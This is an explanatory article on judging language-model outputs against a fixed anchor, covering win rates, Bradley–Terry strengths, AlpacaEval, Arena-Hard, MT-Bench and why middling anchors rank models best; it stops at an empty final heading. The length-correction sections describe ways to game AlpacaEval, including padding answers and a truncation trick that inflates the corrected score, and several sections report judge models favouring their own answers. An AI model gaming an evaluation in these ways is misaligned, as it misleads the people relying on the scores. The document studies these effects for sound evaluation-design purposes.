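# Judging AI outputs and AI-written research against fixed references of known quality

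## What does it mean to judge work against a fixed reference?

Evaluation against a fixed reference measures the quality of open-ended work by comparing it with one piece of work that stays the same from test to test. Open-ended work, such as a chat answer, a consultant's report or a research paper, has no answer key like that of a multiple-choice exam. Many different versions could be good, and competent readers may disagree about which is best. A program can count the words that a text shares with a model answer, but two good answers may share very few. Evaluators therefore rely on the judgment of people or, increasingly since 2023, of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

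The fixed piece of work is the *anchor*. It may be a professional's report, a published paper, or the stored outputs of one language model, called the *baseline model*. The *judge* is the person or language model that picks the better of two outputs or assigns a grade.

An anchor is useful because people already know something about its quality. Suppose a client has accepted and paid for a report. If a judge prefers a system's report to that one, there is some reason to think a client would pay for the system's work too. Ranking first among six systems doesn't provide that evidence, because all six may be poor.

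### Grades, free comparisons and comparisons with an anchor

The simplest way for a judge to assess an output is to read it alone and give it a grade, such as 7 out of 10. This takes little work, and the grade seems to measure the quality of the output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of language-model judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned that grades may miss small differences between outputs and are likely to shift when the evaluator switches judges.

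Later work supports the first worry. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a language-model judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. The judge could often tell tied responses apart when asked directly which was better. In 3,662 tied pairs where the paper's reference measure favored one response, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

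A grade also depends on the judge's own standard, which can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and later newcomers had higher standards than earlier ones. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so people expected more of the answers but still agreed about which was better.

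Free pairwise comparison uses that stability. The judge sees two outputs and names the better one, and over many judgments each competitor is compared with many others. The theory goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in the 1920s wanted to measure qualities such as the seriousness of crimes or the excellence of handwriting. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that British researchers adopted the method to compare standards between examination boards because an examiner's severity does not affect the result. A severe examiner and a lenient one can disagree about how good two scripts are and still agree about which is better.

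Comparing scripts only with each other also leaves out how good they are. Bramley regards this as the most serious practical problem in the British studies. They found differences between boards on a scale of perceived quality, but their design did not tie that scale to examination marks, so nobody could say whether a difference was large enough to matter. A ranking of language models has the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, voters reject both answers about one time in six, and a ranking built only from wins and losses would not show this.

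A forced choice also doesn't always reveal a real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored paired answers an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, with neither side significantly ahead overall. The judges also had to pick a winner, and on many questions their pick changed when they judged again. This is consistent with the finding about hidden differences, because those experimenters selected pairs that they had independent grounds to expect would differ. When the outputs are about equally good, a judge that must choose will produce noise, which is a reason to allow ties and to ask more than once.

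Comparison with an anchor sets two outputs side by side and holds one of them constant. It can show the share of tasks on which a system's work is better than the anchor. It can show that the work is good only if someone has established the anchor's quality by other means, such as expert review. If the anchor is merely the output of a well-known chatbot, the comparison can show only that the system's work is better than that chatbot's.

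Comparing candidates with the same reference can also make judgments more reliable. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested two ways of judging six pieces of advice in each of 300 situations, scoring each piece separately and comparing it directly with a human-written reference. For the two traits of advice it studied, separate scoring needed about seven judge calls per piece to be as reliable as comparison was with 1.6. For general quality, however, separate scoring was more reliable, so the advantage of comparison depends on what the judge is assessing.

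### Three uses of a fixed piece of work

Evaluators show judges fixed pieces of work for different purposes, which are easy to confuse. For example, an evaluator might have a published paper that reviewers scored 8 out of 10. The evaluator could ask a judge whether a new paper is better than the published one, which makes the published paper an *opponent*. If both papers tackle the same problem, the evaluator could instead show the published paper as a guide to what a sound solution contains, and ask only whether the new paper's solution is sound. The published paper is then a *reference answer*. Or the evaluator could tell the judge that the published paper received an 8 and ask what score the new one deserves. This makes the published paper a *scored example*, which, like a reference answer and unlike an opponent, can't win or lose.

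A reference answer helps a judge notice mistakes it would otherwise miss. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers to each question in two orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases, but in only 3 when it was also given a reference solution. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the answers it was judging, so a lack of mathematical ability does not explain all of its errors.

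How much a reference helps depends on how well the judge can use it. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small judges from the Qwen 3 family a reference answer written by a stronger model. On difficult chat comparisons, the reference raised the largest judge's accuracy from 60.1% to 70.3%, with about one and a half times the computation. The smallest judge's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 64.0% to 57.1% with the reference. The researchers also tested a method similar to the scored example, in which the judge first sees several pairs of answers with the correct verdict attached. Seven such pairs raised the largest judge's accuracy by 4.5 points on average, with about eight times the computation.

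Scored examples show a judge what standard of work earns each grade, which is different from showing it which work is better. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), language models marked 55 physics essays, with and without already-marked essays as examples. Without the examples, the models graded too harshly. With them, the spread of their marks moved much closer to that of the human marks, but their ranking of the essays had almost no relation to the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, so this was a poor test of ranking. It does show that a judge can produce a believable set of grades and still give them to the wrong essays.

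Writers on assessment often use the word "anchor" for scored examples too. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), for instance, builds an "anchor set" from 100 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, each of which received the same score from all its reviewers. These papers help calibrate a new paper's grade, and the new paper does not have to beat them.

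### What an anchor saves

The main practical argument for using one opponent is cost. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 language models on 750 tasks. Twenty-two models form 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 pairs, and judging every pair on every task takes 231 × 750 = 173,250 judgments. Comparing the models with a single anchor takes about 22 × 750 = 16,500. (The exact figure is 15,750 if the anchor is one of the 22, since it need not play itself.)

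The gap between comparing all pairs and comparing each model with one anchor widens as models are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. With 100 models and 750 tasks, comparing all pairs would take about 3.7 million judgments, while using one anchor would take about 75,000. Adding a twenty-third model to the original 22 takes 16,500 new judgments under full comparison and 750 with an anchor. This is why benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare every model with one baseline, since anyone may want to run them on a new model.

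Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators about $25 an hour for *PRIMEAPE*, a test of language-model judges in seven languages. Each comparison took 12 minutes, including writing reasons on five criteria. At that rate, having people judge the full comparison of 22 models would cost around $866,000, and the comparison with one anchor would cost around $82,500.

Using an anchor takes no fewer judgments than grading, since grading every output once also takes 16,500. With an anchor, the evaluator gets direct comparisons from the same number of calls, but each call is longer because the judge has to read two outputs.

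### From win rate to strength

The usual score in a comparison with an anchor is the *win rate*, the share of tasks on which the judge prefers the system's output to the anchor's, with a tie counted as half a win. If a system wins 540 of 750 tasks, ties 45 and loses 165, its win rate is (540 + 22.5) / 750 = 75%. A system exactly as good as the anchor should score about 50%. The win rate ignores margins. Don-Yehiya and colleagues let the judge distinguish a slight win from a clear one, but the score counts each as one win.

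Win rates are hard to compare across different opponents, since 75% against a weak anchor may mean less than 40% against a strong one. The *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, deals with this by giving each competitor i a strength sᵢ. The probability that i beats j is then

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

Only the difference between strengths matters, because adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Rearranging the formula gives that difference as the logarithm of the odds of winning:

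sᵢ − sⱼ = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If we treat the win rate as the probability P, the system with a 75% win rate has odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 to 1, against the anchor, so its strength is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above the anchor's. A second system with a 60% win rate against the same anchor would have odds of 1.5 to 1 and a strength ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 above the anchor's. Subtraction puts the first system about 0.69 ahead of the second, even though the two have never been compared directly. That difference corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, so the model predicts that the first system would beat the second on about 67% of tasks.

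In Bramley's general form of the same subtraction, the log odds of A beating B equal the log odds of A beating a third object C minus the log odds of B beating C. An anchor is a C that every other object is compared with. The subtraction is valid only if the judge's preferences fit a single scale of strength, which requires, among other things, that they be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

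A ten-point gain in win rate reflects a larger gain in strength when the win rate is already high. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to strength, while going from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5. Leaderboards often report strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The system with the 75% win rate would be about 191 Elo points above its anchor.

### Language models as judges

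All these calculations take the judge's verdicts as given. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Results like this made language-model judges standard. Zheng and colleagues also described three biases in these judges, which later studies have measured more closely.

*Position bias* is a tendency to favor an output because of where it appears. Mikhailov and colleagues showed pairs of responses in both orders and found that, across twelve judges, whichever response came first won both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second won both times in 4.2%. The better judges showed little position bias, and GPT-5 slightly favored the second response.

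*Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favor longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. The same twelve judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while human annotators chose it in 60.2%. Longer answers often contain more information, so this gap does not isolate the effect of length. Zheng and colleagues isolated it by padding answers that contained lists with reworded copies of the list items. Two of their judges preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

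*Self-preference* is a judge model's tendency to favor its own outputs or others written in a similar style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight unsigned answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The answers were the same in both cases, so their quality cannot explain the difference.

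An evaluator can counter position bias by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict holds, but this does not correct for biases about length or style. Because every competitor faces the same anchor, an anchor that is unusually long or comes from the judge's own model may make every win rate too low. The ranking could stay the same if the bias affects all competitors equally, but a competitor that writes at greater length than its rivals or shares the judge's style would rank too high.

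### Measuring agreement between rankings

Researchers commonly use *Kendall's tau* to test whether a ranking that takes few resources to produce can replace one that takes many. Tau is the number of pairs of competitors that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Four competitors form six pairs, so if two rankings differ on only one pair, tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

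Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of their 22 models as the anchor in turn. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking from all 173,250 comparisons, which means they ordered about 11 of the 231 pairs of models differently. Their average tau with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena was only 0.48, or about 60 pairs ordered differently. The ranking from all comparisons matched the human one slightly better, at 0.495. On average, then, most of the disagreement with people came from the judge and the choice of tasks, and using a single anchor added little.

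## How do AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use a reference?

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Researchers released them in 2023 and 2024 to test chatbots without paying people to read every answer. All three use a language model as the judge, but they use references differently. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every system's answers with the stored answers of one baseline model. In MT-Bench, the judge usually grades each answer on its own, and it receives a reference answer for questions it tends to get wrong.

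### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval began as a development test for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford University. Its 805 instructions resemble the requests that people typed into Alpaca's online demonstration. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it scores a new model:

1. The new model answers all 805 instructions. The baseline model's answers to them are already on file.
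2. For each instruction, the judge reads the new answer and the baseline's answer in random order.
3. The judge gives a probability that the new answer is the better one.
4. The average of the 805 probabilities, as a percentage, is the win rate.

Using probabilities keeps some information about how close each comparison was. If the judge gave the new model a 0.55 probability of winning on every instruction, the win rate would be 55%, whereas counting each verdict as a full win would make it 100%.

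Because the order is random, each instruction needs only one judge call. Position bias can still decide a single comparison, but over 805 instructions it should favor the model and the reference about equally.

In the version of AlpacaEval that Dubois and colleagues studied, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge model, which creates a risk that the judge favors its own answers. They tried two other judges, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, on a handful of models. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral Large both preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. But Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with the GPT-4 judge, 28.2% with Claude and 45.5% when it judged itself, so win rates from different judges are not comparable even when the baseline is the same.

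### The length correction

At first, AlpacaEval did not correct for length, because its designers had found that people also tended to prefer longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could gain from the judge's bias towards length in ways that human readers would probably not have rewarded. Dubois and colleagues showed that adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to do this. GPT-4 Turbo, which by definition scores 50% against its own stored answers, scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise. The request for detail raised Claude 2.1's score from 15.7% to 24.4%.

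Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. The first step is to fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting probabilities, to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression is

P(m beats b on x) = logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + φ(m,b) · tanh(d/σ) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ]

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), a function that turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets has three terms.

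- The *model term*, θ(m) − θ(b), is the difference in general quality. On its own it would make the formula identical to the Bradley–Terry model, with θ as the strength.
- The *length term* depends on d, the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing d by its standard deviation σ puts it on a common scale. The function tanh flattens out toward 1 and −1, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for much less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the judge when it compares these two models.
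- The *instruction term* allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. γ(x) is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ values determine how much it matters for each model.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the remaining probabilities:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) ]

Suppose the model term is −0.5, the length coefficient φ is 1.2, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 1.2 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.91, so the terms sum to 0.41 and the model's predicted chance of winning is 60%. Without the length term, that chance is logistic(−0.5), or 38%, so the model now rates below the baseline instead of above it.

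The corrected number still has the properties of a win rate. It lies between 0 and 100, the baseline scores 50 against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30 into 70. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all models together, and then fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier scores. They also add a small penalty for large values of φ to counter a trick. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would attribute the losses to the answers' short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. With GPT-4's answers, this trick raised the win rate from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. The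 penalty lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, so the trick still inflates it, but much less.

The correction moved many models on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged just over half the length of the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of the open model Mistral that wrote 28% more than the baseline fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The leaderboard's Spearman correlation with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. Like Kendall's tau, Spearman correlation equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

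That gain was measured on 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The agreement also depends on which models are ranked. Arena-Hard's developers later computed it for 20 leading models and found 0.92. Strong models are probably harder to rank among themselves than a mix of strong and weak ones.

### Criticisms of the length correction

The corrected score still depends on how long a model's answers are. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits. Changing the limit moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Ordinary Llama 3 8B scored 22.9% and Mistral Medium 28.6%, so choosing a good length raised the score about as much as switching from one model to the other.

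Dubois and colleagues' own results contain similar swings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a corrected win rate of 21.6% when they asked for concise answers and 33.8% when they asked for detail. Some of this gap may be a real difference in quality, since a short answer can leave out something useful. The correction removes an estimated preference for length itself but doesn't measure whether the extra words were worth reading.

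The Meta and New York researchers argue that many requests have no right length until someone specifies one. A good answer to a question about a tennis player could be two sentences or several pages. Their alternative test adds a word limit to 802 of AlpacaEval's instructions. The anchor for each instruction is the shortest answer from three strong models, and its length sets the limit. Any answer over the limit loses automatically.

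Adding word limits reversed the order of some models. On the ordinary corrected score, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo gets 55.0% and Llama 3 70B gets 34.4%. With word limits, GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. The new test measures whether a model keeps to the limit as well as how good its answers are, so it suits a user who has a limit in mind but is a poor replacement for the original.

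The correction is also unreliable for a model whose answers are always longer than the baseline's. To estimate the result at equal length, the regression needs answers whose relative length varies, preferably on both sides of zero. Suppose a model's answers exceed the baseline's by 1,000 characters on average, with a standard deviation of 300. For most instructions, d/σ is then above 2.3 and tanh(d/σ) is between 0.98 and 1. The length term is almost constant, like the model term, so we can't tell from the data which of them accounts for the model's wins. The penalty on φ favors the model term, which would leave much of the length bias in the corrected score.

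AlpacaEval's length correction may not work well for very long answers. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B in many different ways and noted that corrected AlpacaEval scores might not be robust. One method lengthened answers by about 10,000 characters on average, roughly five times the full length of a typical baseline answer, yet the corrected win rate rose by 1.9 points. On a separate test with known correct answers, the same method made the model worse on one set of questions and barely better on another. A different method added about 12,700 characters and lowered the corrected win rate by 22.3 points. A few runaway answers could account for such averages, so these results raise doubts about the correction but don't measure its error.

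### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard also uses a baseline model, but with harder tasks and a more elaborate judging procedure. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. Software sorted them into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for expert knowledge. A greeting had none, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video had all seven. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and chose 500 from the rest, two from each of 250 high-quality topics.

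The choice of prompts made a large difference. With the selected prompts, the ranking of 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with human votes. Two random sets of 500 prompts from the same website gave correlations of 0.65 and 0.73.

For each Arena-Hard prompt, the judge sees the new model's answer next to a baseline answer, which in the original version came from GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 release of GPT-4. The judge is instructed to write its own solution first. It then compares both answers with that solution, looks for mistakes and missing information, and picks one of five verdicts: the first answer is significantly better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or significantly worse. It then repeats the comparison with the answers' positions swapped. Judging 500 prompts twice gives 1,000 judgments per model, which cost about $20 in 2024.

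A significant loss lowers the score more than a slight one, so the score is not simply the share of comparisons won. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons and report each model's predicted win rate against the baseline. In the basic version, this step doesn't affect the ranking, because every comparison involves the baseline. Each model's strength therefore depends only on its own results, and converting it back into a win rate gives the same number as before the fit.

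The researchers estimated the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the judgments and recalculating the scores. Most margins were two to three points either way, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.3%) and GPT-4o (79.2%) were indistinguishable, but both were clearly ahead of Claude 3 Opus (60.4%). Li and colleagues call two models separable if their 95% intervals do not overlap. Of the 190 possible pairs among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, corrected AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%.

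The Bradley–Terry model helps Arena-Hard correct for style. Li and colleagues add four features to it: the length of the answer and its density of headings, bold type and lists. Each feature enters as the proportional difference between the two answers, (A − B) / (A + B). Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula starts from the absolute gap, so it would treat the two pairs alike.

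Arena-Hard also estimates a single effect of length for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each. If length sways the judge about equally for every model, Arena-Hard's correction should be more reliable for a model that always writes long answers, because it also draws on data from other models.

In a test of style control, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.5% with its usual prompt and 53.5% when the researchers asked it for thorough detail. After the correction, the two scores were 41.7% and 39.8%, so asking for detail no longer helped. Asking for as much formatting as possible lowered the corrected score by almost seven points, which suggests the correction may be too strong for heavily formatted answers.

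In their abstract, Li and colleagues report 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and human preferences, but this is after controlling for style in both and counting only human votes on hard English prompts. Without style control, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation with the general English ranking was 93.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus, and 96.5% with the combined verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

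### MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. In one case, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues designed three ways to judge the answers, and an evaluator can combine them.

In *single-answer grading*, a model's score is the average of 160 grades from 1 to 10, two for each question. With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and LLaMA 13B, which had no training as a chatbot, scored 2.61.

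For *pairwise comparison*, Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare every pair among six models in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie.

The cheaper grading method agreed with human experts almost as often as pairwise comparison did. On first answers, excluding cases where either side declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time with both methods. With ties included, it agreed 66% of the time with pairwise comparison and 60% with grading. Two human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time without ties and 63% with them.

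Grading was much less useful for telling strong models apart. MT-Bench had low separability, meaning it could seldom show that a difference between two models was more than chance, partly because it has few questions and good answers crowd into a few high grades. Li and colleagues found that its ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with human votes, so it usually had the order about right.

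A good MT-Bench grade may also reflect style more than knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a set with about 77 times as much text. The models scored 5.95 and 6.00 on MT-Bench, but 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

*Reference-guided grading* adds a reference answer to either of the other two methods. It is for questions that have a correct answer, such as those in mathematics and reasoning.

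In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the judge, GPT-4, wrote its own reference. It first solved each problem without seeing any other answers, and the researchers then pasted its solution into the judging prompt. Errors fell from 14 cases in 20 to 3, which is more surprising because GPT-4 received no information it could not have produced itself.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also tests a single prompt that contains both answers and tells GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before judging them. GPT-4 still accepted a wrong answer in 6 of the 20 cases. One problem asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The correct answer is 19, which GPT-4 found when it worked alone. But when it judged one answer of 19 and another of 20, its solution repeated the faulty derivation of 20 line by line, and it declared 20 correct.

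Arena-Hard's judge sees both competitors' answers before it writes its own solution, as in this intermediate test. Producing the solution separately and storing it would protect the judge from being misled by those answers and save it from solving the same problem again for every new model. It is uncertain how much this would help, because with only ten problems, a gap between six errors and three could easily be chance, and newer models solve such problems far more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023.

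If the judge can't solve the problem, the reference it writes will be wrong, and the judge may mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with that reference. Evaluators can instead take the reference from a stronger model, as Jayarao and colleagues did, or from a human expert.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The scores from these early studies are out of date because their baselines, judges and competitors were models from 2023 and 2024, which current systems far surpass. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have also both changed their baselines since they first appeared. The procedures have lasted longer. *JudgeBench* (2024) used Arena-Hard's judging instructions, without its tasks or baseline, to compare how well language models judge. *FairJudge* (2026), which proposes a less biased judge, cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as the work that established large-scale evaluation by human preference and pairwise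 comparison.

Researchers also use the benchmarks to check new methods. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves, and this measure had a correlation of 0.64 with the width of the error margins on Arena-Hard. They cite MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as typical of judging that compares models of clearly different ability. They imitated this kind of judging with answers from six models of varied strength, and built a harder test from six answers by a single model.

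When the order of the varied answers changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts for 7.2% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat for 14.3%. For answers from one model, the figures were 25.0% and 43.6%. Human verdicts also conflicted when different annotators saw the two orders, for 14.5% of the varied pairs and 33.2% of the pairs from one model. A judge that looks dependable on a leaderboard with a wide range of models may therefore be much less dependable when a developer uses it to compare two versions of the same model.

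Feng and colleagues reduced inconsistency by 16.1% by having the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. They conclude that judges otherwise tend to change their criteria with the answers they are comparing. Arena-Hard's judge writes a new solution in every game, so its standard may shift in the same way. A stored reference answer, like the ones in MT-Bench, would at least give the judge the same solution to compare against each time.

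## Which reference tells competitors apart best?

A very strong model is a poor anchor for ranking other models, even though a win against it is impressive. Of the 22 anchors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried, the strongest model gave the least accurate ranking. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both took their anchors from among the strongest models of their day.

### Twenty-two anchors compared

The experiment used Arena-Hard-v2.0, a later version of the benchmark with 500 difficult requests, such as programming and logic problems, and 250 creative writing tasks. The judges were five open models: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. Each judge compared every pair of models on every task, for a total of 866,250 judgments. The comparisons involving a given anchor produce a ranking of the models, and Kendall's tau measures how closely it matches the ranking from all pairs.

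The table shows seven of the 22 anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column measures how often the anchor separates two competitors.

| Anchor | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.913 | 0.495 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
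| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that ranked near the middle of the group. The ranking it produced put 5 of the 231 pairs in a different order from the all-pairs ranking. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with 21 pairs in a different order. Tau was high for anchors near the middle of the group and low for those at both ends.

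The same anchor, o3, also produced the ranking that matched human opinion least. That ranking ordered 34% of pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, compared with 21% for the ranking based on Qwen3 32B. With each of the five judges, o3 was the worst anchor by both measures.

The evidence on weak anchors is less consistent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick ranked among the weakest models and was the second-worst anchor. With the two GPT-OSS judges, it was a better-than-average anchor, with taus of 0.922 and 0.905. Each judge produces its own ranking of the models, so the GPT-OSS judges may not have placed Maverick near the bottom.

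A smaller test on AlpacaEval's instructions shows how much a weak anchor can hurt. It covered 11 models whose abilities varied widely, and DeepSeek-V3 was the judge. Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, was the worst anchor, with a tau of 0.600. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B tied for best at 0.964. The preview release of GPT-4 Turbo, from the same family as AlpacaEval's baseline, was second worst at 0.782.

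Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier found evidence against using strong models as references. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, they used each of 18 models in turn as the reference. With most of the strong judges, a stronger reference gave a ranking that agreed less with Chatbot Arena. They did not explain the effect but advised more caution in choosing a reference.

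Changing the anchor doesn't always matter much, and the main risk is picking an extreme one. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, reports that switching the baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 changed the win rates but left the ranking largely stable. This fits the larger experiment, where most anchors produced rankings that correlated with the all-pairs ranking at a tau of about 0.9 or more.

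### Why middling anchors work

Consider one task on which M competitors face the same anchor. Suppose that k of them beat it and the other M − k lose. The result gives us a reason to prefer each winner to each loser, but no reason to prefer one winner to another or one loser to another. Of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of competitors, the task therefore separates

k × (M − k)

In a group of 22 models, each anchor has 21 opponents, which form 210 pairs. If 10 of the 21 beat the anchor on a task, the task separates 10 × 11 = 110 pairs (52%). If five beat it, the task separates 80 pairs (38%), and if only one does, 20 pairs (10%). If none or all of them beat it, the task separates no pairs. The maximum is always close to half, so even the best task leaves about half of the pairs undecided. The number falls slowly near the maximum (seven winners still separate 98 pairs), so an evaluator doesn't need to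 find the exact median model.

This explains the poor result for o3, which beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 tasks. Those tasks used two thirds of the judgments but separated no pairs of models. Even if the other 250 tasks had split the models as evenly as possible, o3 would have separated only about 17% of pairs on an average task, ignoring ties. If every value of k from 0 to 21 were equally common, an anchor would separate 33%. Gemma 3 27B came closer to this pattern because its tasks were divided fairly evenly between those where few models beat it and those where many did.

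A good anchor has to be middling on individual tasks, not just on average. A model that beat every competitor on half of the tasks and lost to every competitor on the other half would have a win rate of 50% but wouldn't tell any of them apart.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure how well an anchor tells competitors apart by its *informativeness*, the share of cases, across all tasks and pairs of competitors, in which the two competitors receive different verdicts against the anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, informativeness ranged from 45.5% with o3 as the anchor to 61.1% with o3 Mini.

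Both numbers are higher than the derivation allows, probably because the judge could give five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win. If a slight loss and a clear loss count as different, the judge can still separate two competitors that both lose to o3. A judge that sorts competitors into c groups of equal size separates about 1 − 1/c of the pairs, which is half with two groups and four fifths with five. But the rankings count a slight win and a clear win the same, so the extra verdicts don't affect them, and the 45.5% probably overstates how useful o3 is for those rankings.

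Informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in how well the anchors reproduced the all-pairs ranking, but anchors that are almost equally informative can still perform very differently. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B had informativeness of 57.8% and 57.6%, but taus of 0.957 and 0.844. This may be because a judge's preferences are not always transitive, so two competitors' different verdicts against the anchor can imply the wrong order between them.

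### How many tasks a ranking needs

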